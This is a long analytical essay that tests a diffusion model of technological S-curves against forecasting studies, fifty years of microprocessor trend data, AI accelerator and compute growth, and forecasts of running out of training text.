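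A sixth formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined Wright's law and Moore's law. It fitted the known data well but predicted unseen data so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. It had only one more parameter than either law alone, whereas the diffusion model has at least eleven more than a straight line. Nagy and colleagues also found that forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Outperforming other formulas on one technology, even a famous one, is therefore weak evidence for a formula.

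Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on similar data. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Each forecast used only the five latest yearly changes, which allowed 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. They also worked out how large the errors should be. If m is the number of past changes and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the variance of the yearly changes, is

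(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

In the formula for squared forecast error, the τ term comes from shocks accumulating over the τ years ahead, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the average change from only m past changes. A forecast ten years ahead typically misses by 7.7 times the usual yearly scatter when it is based on five past changes, and by 4.3 times when it is based on sixteen. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives, but allowing shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated removed most of the discrepancy.

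The diffusion model's network of ten technologies improves the forecast only if its errors are smaller than these. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of a transistor's cost fell by 0.50 a year on average, with a scatter of 0.24, so the cost fell about 150-fold over ten years. A ten-year forecast from sixteen past changes would typically miss by a factor of about three, or about four with correlated shocks.

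Both hold-out tests are limited as guides to S-curves because they cover costs rather than performance, and none of their formulas has a ceiling. Farmer and Lafond also used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They left out 13 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Even among the technologies they kept, real progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years.

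The same procedure works for the diffusion model. Its rates, starting levels and links are fitted to the data before a cut-off year and then frozen, and its forecast is scored against both rivals and an ordinary logistic curve. The test is then repeated with other cut-offs. The most informative cut-off is in the middle of a stall, because from there the logistic curve stays flat, the exponential keeps climbing, and the diffusion model resumes growth only if the neighbours are ahead. A cut-off during steady growth would barely distinguish the candidates.

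A test on later data withheld from fitting goes wrong most easily through hindsight. A modeller who knows that chipmakers turned to multiple cores when clock frequency stalled may add a "cores" technology in the right place, even though the fitting program never sees the later data. Overlapping forecasts are a subtler problem. Their errors are not independent, so a thousand of them can contain much less information than a thousand independent forecasts would. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond generated artificial histories from their model, forecast those in the same way, and checked whether the real errors fell within the resulting range.

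### Why the ceiling stays hidden

The most serious difficulty affects any model with a ceiling. When a logistic curve reaches a fraction f of its ceiling, its early exponential trend, if continued, would be 1/(1 − f) times higher. This is because the curve is at f times the ceiling, while the exponential is at f/(1 − f) times the ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by S-curve | Position, if the early doubling time is two years |
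|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 13 years before halfway |
| 10% | 1.11 | 6 years before halfway |
| 50% | 2 | Halfway |
| 90% | 10 | 6 years after halfway |

In practice the bend is even harder to see, because nobody knows the original exponential. The forecaster fits one to the data, and its slope absorbs part of the bend. For ten years of yearly values ending at 10% of the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential is within 3% of every value, and its doubling time is 2.05 years instead of the original 2. If the ten years end at 50% of the ceiling, the largest miss is still only 13%. Technology data ordinarily scatter by about 10%, which hides the ceiling completely in the first case and partly in the second.

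Small measurement errors can also greatly change the estimated ceiling. A logistic curve has three parameters, so three exact measurements determine it. For example, a curve that starts at 1, initially doubles every two years and has a ceiling of 1,000 might be measured in years 0, 5 and 10. If the middle measurement is 1% too high, the estimated ceiling is 524. If it is 1% too low, the estimate is about 18,400, and if it is 2% too low, no logistic curve passes through all three points. If the measurements are instead taken in years 0, 10 and 20, with the level past half its ceiling by year 20, a 1% error in the middle one changes the estimate by only about 2%.

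Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, studied this problem with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. They varied the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered, and published tables of the resulting uncertainty. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives a typical example, in which the ceiling is uncertain by ±20% at 95% confidence when the data cover about half the fitted curve and each point has an error of about 10%. The tables are less helpful than they seem, because a forecaster must already know roughly where the ceiling is to know that the data cover half the curve. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, so the tables leave out the risk that the real process follows some other curve.

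Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues show how large that risk can be in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), where they construct S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and bend only afterwards. Curves with different ceilings are identical before the bend, so even unlimited perfect measurements from before the bend could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to those measurements would still give a definite ceiling, but it would come from the choice of formula, not the data.

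The fitted curves also tend to level off too early and too low. Modis reports that fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling, usually the one from the fit that gives most weight to recent points. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated turning point kept moving later as the forecast date did, until the real one arrived. A paper of July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 infections worldwide would eventually total 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

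Forecasters still disagree about how much of the curve they need before making a forecast. Modis is willing to forecast from half, while *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, notes that some people trust no estimate made before the midpoint. Evidence from Zika outbreaks in Brazil supports the stricter view. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, the estimated final size of the epidemic stabilised only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. The 2026 study of AI research ideas has a similar limitation, as it says the period after 2022 provides too little data for a definitive claim about language models.

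In the diffusion model, the diffusion rate σ affects a technology only through its ceiling, so when the ceiling can't be estimated from the data, neither can σ. For a technology at 1% of its ceiling, doubling the ceiling raises the growth rate by about half a percent, from 0.99r to 0.995r. At 90%, it raises the growth rate more than fivefold. A technology that has never come near its ceiling therefore gives almost no information about σ, however many data points there are.

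One solution is to estimate the ceiling from something other than the trend. Epoch AI assumed that transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and predicted from this that graphics-processor performance would plateau between 2027 and 2035. The forecast could still be wrong, but a reader can dispute the physical assumption behind it. Roman and Bertolotti suggest calibrating future versions with maturity indicators such as the technology readiness level, a scale that usually runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use). That would provide a ceiling, but a poor one for testing the model, because every successful technology ends at 9 and its curve must flatten there, even if its performance is still improving.

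## Matching the model to fifty years of processor data

Processors are a good test of the diffusion model because clock frequency stopped rising about twenty years ago while closely related technologies kept growing. Clock frequency is therefore known to have a ceiling, and there are two decades of data from after it stalled.

### The data behind the chart

The hardware chart in *Toward a new AI winter* plots five series from about 1970 to 2020: transistors per chip, single-thread performance, clock frequency, power and number of cores. Mark Horowitz, a chip designer at Stanford, and five colleagues collected the original data for a chart that ended in 2010. Karl Rupp later digitised that chart and added newer chips, mostly server processors from Intel, AMD and IBM. *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020) runs to 2019, and a later update extends to 2021.

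The chart contains fewer measurements than it appears to. Geerolf (2024), in *Microprocessor Trend Data*, counts 100 transistor figures, 102 each for frequency and power, 91 for cores and 76 for single-thread performance. That is about two chips a year, and digitising introduced a small reading error into most of the early points.

"Power" is thermal design power, a rating rather than a measurement of the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove. The core series counts logical cores, so a core that runs two threads at once counts twice. Single-thread performance is a score on SPECint, a standard set of test programs. The test changed in 2017, so newer scores are multiplied by 9 to match the old scale, a factor that comes from a single Intel chip.

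The table gives the highest value for any CPU (a general-purpose processor, not a graphics chip) in each year. The records in a column belong to different chips.

| Series | 1971 | 2011 | 2021 | Yearly growth, 2011–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2,308 | 2.6 billion | 57 billion | 35% |
| Clock frequency | 0.00074 GHz | 3.47 GHz | 3.2 GHz | −1% |
| Power | 0.5 W | 130 W | 290 W | 8% |
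| Logical cores | 1 | 20 | 80 | 15% |
| Single-thread score | none | 47 | 105 | 8% |

Moore's law holds up well. The transistor count doubled about every 2.0 years from 1971 to 2011 and about every 2.3 years after that, a slowdown too small to notice on a logarithmic chart covering fifty years. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) uses the highest count in each year, so its 2021 figure of 58.2 billion is for the largest chip, AMD's Radeon MI250 graphics processor, rather than an average one. Using the record CPU instead, Apple's M1 Max with 57 billion, gives almost the same doubling time.

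Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, checked the trend on a much larger set of 4,031 CPUs and graphics processors (GPUs) released since 2000. Transistor counts were still rising exponentially. Smaller transistors explained most of the rise, but the largest GPUs had also grown in area. The CPU data have a gap because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts in the mid-2010s, so extending the series depends on the companies that still publish them.

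### Why frequency stopped rising

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what happens when a transistor shrinks and its voltage falls in proportion. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Shrinking every length by a factor of 1.4 fits twice as many transistors into the same area and lets each switch 1.4 times as fast.

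| After one shrink | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | × 2 |

The middle column shows Dennard scaling. While it holds, each generation of chips is denser and faster but no hotter. In the right-hand column, the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

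The industry never followed the rule closely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, then fell roughly in proportion to transistor size until the 130-nanometre generation. Designers also roughly doubled clock speeds each generation, instead of raising them by a factor of 1.4, partly by splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps. Power per unit of area rose about thirtyfold.

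Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and the current that leaks through it while it is off grows exponentially as designers lower that threshold. How steeply it grows depends on temperature, which shrinking the transistor does not change. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower, so designers had to trade speed against energy. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) puts the practical minimum near 1 volt. It adds a second limit, the insulating layer under the transistor's gate, which leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

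The date when Dennard scaling ended depends on what one measures. Horowitz and colleagues described the voltage problem in 2005, while The Shape of Code puts the end of frequency growth in 2007. Sun and colleagues found that GPUs made on most processes up to 2019 still drew between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimetre, as if Dennard scaling still held. They credit much of this to design techniques such as switching off idle parts of the chip and adjusting voltage and frequency to the workload.

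None of this resembles the mechanism in the diffusion model, where a stalled technology starts improving again once its neighbours pull ahead. Frequency stalled while its closest neighbour, transistor count, was growing as fast as ever. Improvements in related technologies did not raise clock speeds either. In 2007, for example, manufacturers moved to a new gate insulator based on materials such as hafnium oxide, which eased one of the two leakage problems, but clock speeds stayed flat.

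### The five series, and whether frequency resumed

On its own, the frequency series is a decent S-curve. The 1971 clock speed was 1/4,700 of the 2011 record. A logistic curve that starts at that fraction of its ceiling and has the growth rate of transistor counts, 0.34 a year, reaches 95% of the ceiling after 33 years, in about 2005. That is close to the real date, although the curve is roughly four times too high in 1981. But this is the ordinary logistic equation with a fixed ceiling, and it doesn't involve diffusion.

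Clock frequency did not resume its growth. The Shape of Code's *Median system CPU clock frequency over last 15 years* (2024) examined 2.3 million processor records from computers running BSD, a family of operating systems. The median clock frequency stayed at about 2.5 GHz from 2008 to 2022, and only a tenth of the machines ran above 3.5 GHz.

The number of cores grew instead. A core running at half speed can work at a lower voltage, so two of them can do the same work as one full-speed core while using less power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, estimated that two more generations of shrinking would allow four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each about 32% faster. Chipmakers added cores because frequency was stuck, and doing so did not raise the frequency limit.

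So the multicore chip, Roman and Bertolotti's example of a restart, fails as an example whichever quantity y stands for. Clock frequency levelled off and did not restart, while the total work a chip can do kept growing without a clear plateau, because cores began to multiply at about the time frequency levelled off. Multiplying the single-thread score by the number of logical cores gives a rough upper limit on total work. For top Intel server chips, this limit rose about fifteenfold from 2011 to 2021, or 31% a year. Real programs gain less, since two threads on one core share its resources and most programs have parts that cannot run in parallel.

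Roman and Bertolotti also write that transistor counts avoided the plateau because the number of cores increased. Rupp reverses cause and effect, and he is surely right. Transistor counts kept rising because transistors kept shrinking, and extra cores were one way of using them. Rupp also guessed that the number of cores would grow in proportion to transistors, which proved too optimistic for CPUs. From 2011 to 2021 the record transistor count rose 22-fold, while the record number of logical cores rose fourfold, or about sixfold counting the 128 that AMD reached in 2019.

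The core count stays at 1 for three decades and then rises rapidly. The published model cannot produce this delay, because in the model a technology with room to grow starts growing immediately, and one without room gets a higher ceiling as soon as its neighbours are ahead of it.

Single-thread performance is the strongest case for diffusion. Its growth slowed in the mid-2000s, but the annual record has still risen by about 7 or 8% a year since then. In the model, a technology grows this way when its neighbours slowly raise its ceiling and it follows close behind. Memory bandwidth may be one of those neighbours. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fitted a formula to published SPEC integer results in which the score rises with memory bandwidth to the power 0.72 and with clock frequency to the power 0.2. Doubling the memory bandwidth goes with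 a 65% higher score, and doubling the frequency with only 15%. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, may be another. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, attributes most of the recent gains to compilers that learned to spread work across a chip's parallel units. If so, part of the "single-thread" growth is really multicore growth.

Power rose, although it looks flat on the chart and Rupp expected it to stay flat. The highest rating for a CPU went from 130 watts in 2011 to 290 in 2021, and the Radeon MI250 draws 500. By the model's definition of a restart, power is the one stalled series that arguably restarted. But higher power use is a drawback that manufacturers accepted to get more computing out of their chips, so the rise isn't a technological advance in itself.

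The remaining series, transistor counts, follows a straight line on a log scale with no sign of leveling off. Between 1971 and 2011, power doubled about every 4.9 years and transistor counts every 2.0 years. The model cannot fit both with its published settings, which give every technology the same growth rate.

### Subtracting transistors from watts

Real calibration is hard because the data series have different units, not because of the number of parameters. Diffusion depends on the neighbours' levels minus the technology's own level, so all the levels must be in a common unit. A clock speed of 3.47 gigahertz, for example, cannot be subtracted from a count of 2.6 billion transistors. A modeller has to rescale the series first, and the result depends on the scaling chosen.

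An obvious choice is to divide each series by its first value, so that everything starts at 1 in 1971. Another is to divide by the latest value, so that everything ends at 1 in 2021. Here is what each choice implies for 2011, with transistors and frequency as the only two technologies:

| | 1971 = 1 | 2021 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in 2011 | 1.1 million | 0.05 |
| Frequency in 2011 | 4,700 | 1.08 |
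| Which is ahead? | Transistors | Frequency |
| What the model predicts for frequency | Its ceiling rises and growth resumes | Its ceiling stays put and it remains flat |

The same data give opposite forecasts. The right-hand column matches what happened, but it uses values from 2021, which nobody had in 2011. It also implies that frequency should start growing again soon after 2021, once transistors pass it, and that date results only from the choice of base year.

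The left-hand column can fit the data if diffusion is extremely weak. For the frequency ceiling to rise by less than 10% between 2011 and 2021 despite the transistors' enormous lead, σ would have to be below about 6 millionths per year. Since the growth rate r is about 0.34 per year, σ/r would be less than 1/50,000, compared with 1 in the published baseline. Diffusion that weak has no noticeable effect on frequency, the technology it was supposed to revive.

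Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem either, because the result still depends on the unit. The base-10 logarithm of the 1971 clock speed is 5.9 in hertz and −3.1 in gigahertz. The model cannot handle a negative level, which would keep falling forever under the logistic equation. Expressing each series as a fraction of its own ceiling would give a common unit, but the modeller is still trying to estimate that ceiling.

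The choice of unit also determines the final proportions in the model. On the reading of the ceiling equation that fits the published results, every technology in a connected network ends at the same level. If the modeller scales everything to 1 in 2021, the final proportions are those of a chip with 57 billion transistors and a 3.2 GHz clock. A different base year gives different final proportions. The real series show no sign of converging. Between 1971 and 2021, CPU records rose by factors of about 25 million for transistors, 4,300 for frequency, 580 for power and 80 for logical cores, and the gaps between most of them were still widening in 2021.

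A fairer test would use technologies that already share a unit. Sun and colleagues compare CPUs and GPUs by how many floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) they can perform per second. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, CPUs could generally perform about a tenth as many as GPUs. By 2019 the best server CPU had more than half the capacity of Nvidia's Tesla V100, then the most powerful GPU, thanks to more cores and to instructions that apply one operation to many numbers at once. GPUs had long worked that way, so this change in CPUs may be the nearest thing to diffusion in the hardware record. Catching up would not be enough to confirm the model, since two independent S-curves can also converge. The test should check whether CPUs improved faster in the years when GPUs were furthest ahead.

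### Two orders of magnitude against seven

Even with the units settled, the published settings produce too little growth to match the processor data. A technology that starts at 1 with a ceiling of 100 can grow by two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) before it stalls. In the two-technology run, diffusion raised the final level to 316, which adds another half an order of magnitude. Transistor counts have grown by 7.4 orders of magnitude.

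The model's timing is also off. If r = 0.01 represents the growth rate of transistor counts, one time unit is about 11 days. On that scale, the early technology in the two-technology run stalls about 15 years after the start, in 1986, and is growing again by 1993, whereas real clock speeds were in the middle of their fastest growth during that period.

One way to get more range is to start the transistor series much lower. To grow 25-million-fold and still be at no more than a tenth of its ceiling in 2021, the series would have to start at about 1/250,000,000 of that ceiling. The model would then match the straight line very well, but only because it had become a plain exponential with a ceiling no chip has come near. The other way is to raise σ/r, but that makes the frequency problem worse, because stronger diffusion would have revived clock speeds.

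### AI accelerators up to 2026

Rupp's chart stops in 2021 and consists mostly of CPUs, while most of the money has since gone to accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman estimates that accelerator performance in 16-bit operations has grown 36% a year. Transistor counts grew at a similar rate over the last decade of Rupp's data, and Rahman lists them among the main causes of the performance growth, along with designs specialised for AI.

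Clock frequency has a different history on GPUs. Sun and colleagues found that it tripled, from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, and call it the most important factor behind GPU performance. Epoch AI found instead that the number of cores alone accounts for 94% of the variation in GPU performance, and clock speed alone for 48%. Sun and colleagues' own data fit Epoch AI's finding better. They report that performance per watt doubled every three to four years and that the power of flagship GPUs doubled. Together these imply a 16- to 32-fold performance gain over twelve years, and a threefold faster clock explains only part of it. GPU clocks were catching up with CPU clocks and did not exceed the level at which CPUs had stalled.

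Price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates growth of 49% a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which also works out to growth of 49% a year over the nine years between them.

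Over those three years, price-performance grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then at a rate close to doubling each year. One product generation replacing another explains the whole pattern, without a ceiling, even though it looks like the stall and restart characteristic of the diffusion model. The series is an average over the chips customers bought, and it jumped because they switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Epoch AI also assigns most chips a single price for their whole sales life, so nearly all of the movement comes from buyers changing chips. Better chips were already on sale during the apparent stall, including Amazon's Trainium2, which had more than four times the price-performance of Nvidia's H100 in the same data, although Epoch AI prices Amazon's and Google's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which raises their measured price-performance.

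Energy efficiency has not stalled. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), it doubles about every two years among leading chips, and the H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Sun and colleagues measured a longer doubling time of three to four years, but they looked at GPUs in general, many of them made for games.

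Growth in computing power once shifted from higher frequencies to more cores, and it has now shifted from the single chip to the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter rose about tenfold between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Roughly, better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 2.6 and higher spending for a factor of 3.9. The diffusion model on its own has no variable for money.

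Computing power sold per quarter has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth at 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Power looks nearly flat on Rupp's chart, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has been doubling every 10 months.

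Even within accelerators, the growth rate depends on the quantity chosen for y. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6 times. These figures imply doubling times of 8.7 and 5.5 months, so two people calibrating the model to the same chips could reasonably get growth rates that differ by 60%.

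## Matching the model to language-model training data and compute

The language-model chart in *Toward a new AI winter* shows each model as a dot whose height is the number of tokens in its training data. A nearly flat line shows an estimate of how much usable public text people have written. In the caption, Roman and Bertolotti describe the chart as "illustrating the rapid acceleration of AI capabilities", but it doesn't measure capabilities. The chart runs from 2020 to 2034, though its data stop in 2024. It comes from the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast by researchers mostly at Epoch AI.

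The dots rise roughly along a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, and none of the measured data levels off. The saturation that Roman and Bertolotti see comes from the forecast, in which the two lines meet in 2028. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reprints the chart with a caption that begins with the word "Projections".

### How the forecast arrives at 2028

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's search index contains 250 billion pages, with a 95% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They expect this stock to grow by between 0 and 10% a year.

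Much of the text is too low in quality to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues judge from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without much loss of performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, with less benefit each time, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as multiplying the stock by three to five. With middle values of 20% and four, 510 trillion becomes about 400 trillion, the "effective stock" on the chart.

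For demand, they fitted a line to the logarithms of dataset sizes for about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The sizes grew 2.4-fold a year (interval about 1.9 to 3.0). The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Growing from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens at that rate takes 4.2 years. They gave equal weight to a second projection, based on how much data future computing budgets could use. The two projections stay close until about 2030. Their median date for full use is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

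That range is narrow for such a poorly known stock because demand grows so fast that a fourfold error in the stock moves the date by only 1.6 years. On a separate page, Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would take them from 10 trillion to 400 trillion in 2.8 years, around the end of 2026. The date also comes about a year earlier if developers "overtrain", giving a small model more data than its computing budget strictly justifies because small models are cheaper to run.

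### Dataset size as the level, text as the ceiling

To put this into the diffusion model, let the level y be the size of the largest training set and the ceiling u the effective stock. Both are in tokens, so the problem of units that spoiled the processor comparison doesn't arise yet. Growth of 2.4-fold a year means r = 0.88 per year, which makes one time unit at the published r of 0.01 last about four days. Here is an ordinary S-curve with a fixed ceiling of 400 trillion, starting from Llama 3, next to the plain exponential:

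| Year | Exponential (trillion tokens) | S-curve (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| 2026 | 86 | 73 |
| 2028 | 498 | 226 |
| 2030 | 2,867 | 353 |

In 2026 the two differ by 15%, and nobody outside the companies can measure that difference. OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so those models were already missing from the 2024 data. Estimates for 2026 vary by much more than 15%. Epoch AI's faster growth rate would give about 205 trillion tokens, while Nesov (2026) calculates in the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest models of 2026 could make good use of 160 trillion.

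It is also hard to find a reason in the real process for growth to slow before the text runs out, as it does on the S-curve. In the forecast, demand keeps its pace until the text is exhausted. On the S-curve, the training set would be growing only 1.5-fold a year by 2028, with nearly half the stock unused. The second hundred trillion tokens cost about as much to download as the first. Falling quality could explain the slowdown, since developers presumably take the best text first, but the effective stock already leaves out the worst text.

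The results also depend on which stock is used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and training sets are approaching that limit. That figure is a fortieth of the effective stock, and Llama 3's training set had already passed it by 2024. If u is 10 trillion and y is 15 trillion, the logistic equation makes training sets shrink.

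### What could raise the ceiling

The ways of getting past the text limit mostly don't depend on how far ahead any neighbouring technology is.

Some of them are one-off additions. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens in total, and messaging apps about the same. Using all of this text would bring the raw stock to about 3 quadrillion tokens and delay the shortage by only a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of it, because of privacy, low quality and its division among rival companies. They estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion, which they also consider too little to prevent a shortage.

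Books are another source. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported (*AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, 2026) that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. A million books of 100,000 words each come to only about 0.125 trillion tokens, or 0.03% of the effective stock, so the companies must want them for their quality.

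Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write, is the most important addition and the hardest to fit into the equations. The two main kinds are new material, such as textbooks, and rephrased human text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), several developers were spending heavily on rephrased text by August 2025, and OpenAI had presented synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5.

The best evidence on how much synthetic data helps comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which a team at Meta trained more than 1,000 models. With a large data budget, training on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text was 5 to 10 times faster than training on natural text alone to the same accuracy at predicting text. Rephrased text alone gave no speedup. Mixtures with generated textbooks showed signs of model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when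 models train on other models' output.

The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. If that holds for the largest models, rephrasing raises the ceiling set by the supply of human tokens by about 43%, which delays reaching it by five months at 2.4-fold annual growth. The faster training from rephrasing is a much larger benefit, but it comes from getting more out of each token, so it does not change u.

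Better data efficiency has the same effect. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that improved training methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 10^0.4 a year, or about 2.5, while demand for data grows by 10^0.38 a year. The two rates would nearly cancel if the efficiency gain came entirely from using less data, but only part of it does, and nobody knows how large that part is. Including data efficiency in the model requires redefining y as effective data, so that each year's tokens count for more than the previous year's.

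Synthetic data also reverses the sign of one effect in the ceiling equation. Better language models write better training text, so their progress raises their own ceiling, whereas in the equation a technology's progress can only slow the rise of its own ceiling.

Progress can also shrink the supply, which the model does not allow because its ceilings never fall. Monthly questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell from more than 200,000 at the site's peak to under 50,000 two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran a detector over 490,000 English-language web pages and, in the July 2026 sample, found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Such detectors misjudge individual pages but are more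 reliable for large collections. Old text mostly stays online, so the total may still be rising, but the human-written part is growing more slowly than the web.

One version of the mapping does give diffusion a plausible job. Make computing power the neighbour, and express it as the number of tokens that a training run of that size could best use. Villalobos and colleagues do this conversion with a standard rule for dividing compute between model size and data:

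D = √(20 · C / 6)

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run and D is the number of tokens. For example, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP needs about 400 trillion tokens. Nesov allows for newer model designs that need more data, and estimates that training will need 350 trillion tokens in 2027 and 900 trillion in 2028, while perhaps 200 trillion unique tokens are available. Compute's lead over data would then average about 425 trillion tokens between 2027 and 2028. The diffusion rate σ would have to be about 0.47 a year, roughly half of r, for this lead to double the ceiling within the year.

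This value of σ/r is reasonable, since the published baseline has σ equal to r. For clock frequency, σ/r had to be below 1/50,000. The result here still isn't a fit, because the doubling is an assumption. A test would need a yearly count of the usable tokens developers obtained from every source, which they don't publish.

Nesov expects developers to work around the limit on data. He suggests that when a training run would need 4.5 times as much data as exists, they will train on the data about 2.1 times and make the model about 2.1 times larger than it would otherwise be. Progress would then continue, somewhat less efficiently, with a fixed amount of unique text.

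Views differ on how much the supply of training data will limit scaling. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) treats data as already a tighter limit than compute, and proposes training specialised generators to turn human text into more training text. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* summarises a study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, of compute, power and data up to 2030, which found that each obstacle could probably be overcome. Public data on training-set sizes have shown no plateau, but they are now too sparse to reveal one.

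### Compute, efficiency and prices

Roman and Bertolotti could have chosen inputs other than training data. The table lists the main candidates and whether the published model could produce the shape of each.

| Quantity | Change per year | Period | Latest figure | Could the model produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per training set | × 2.4 | 2010–2024 | 15 trillion (Llama 3) | Yes, as a line with no bend yet |
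| Compute per frontier language model | × 5 | Since 2020 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | The steady growth, but not the slowdown of 2020 |
| Compute needed for a fixed performance | ÷ 2.8 to ÷ 4 | Up to 2025 | Halves every 6 to 8 months | Yes, turned upside down |
| Price per token, cheap models | ÷ 1.9 | 2020–2026 | $0.10 per million or less | Roughly, turned upside down |
| Price per token, flagship models | No clear trend | 2020–2026 | Up to $150 per million | No |

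Training compute is the best-documented quantity. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run it lists is that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Nesov estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and six years of fourfold growth would bring that to 1.2 × 10^27, so if Nesov's estimate is right, the compute of the largest run has grown closer to fourfold than fivefold a year.

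The individual estimates are rough. Epoch AI marks its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true value is between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a fourfold range equivalent to almost a year of growth.

In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether the growth rate of training compute had changed, comparing a plain exponential with one whose growth rate changes once. For all notable AI models since 2010, the plain exponential had the better BIC score, with growth of 4.1-fold a year. For the ten largest models at any time, the exponential with a changing rate scored better by 21 points, even after the researchers left out two game-playing systems with unusually high compute. Growth for this group slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. For the ten largest language models, it slowed to fivefold a year around 2020.

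According to Epoch AI, the 2020 bend occurred because language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. They began as small projects and grew faster than the rest of AI, but once they caught up, they could grow only as fast as the frontier did. This is a better explanation than that the bend was the start of an S-curve's flattening.

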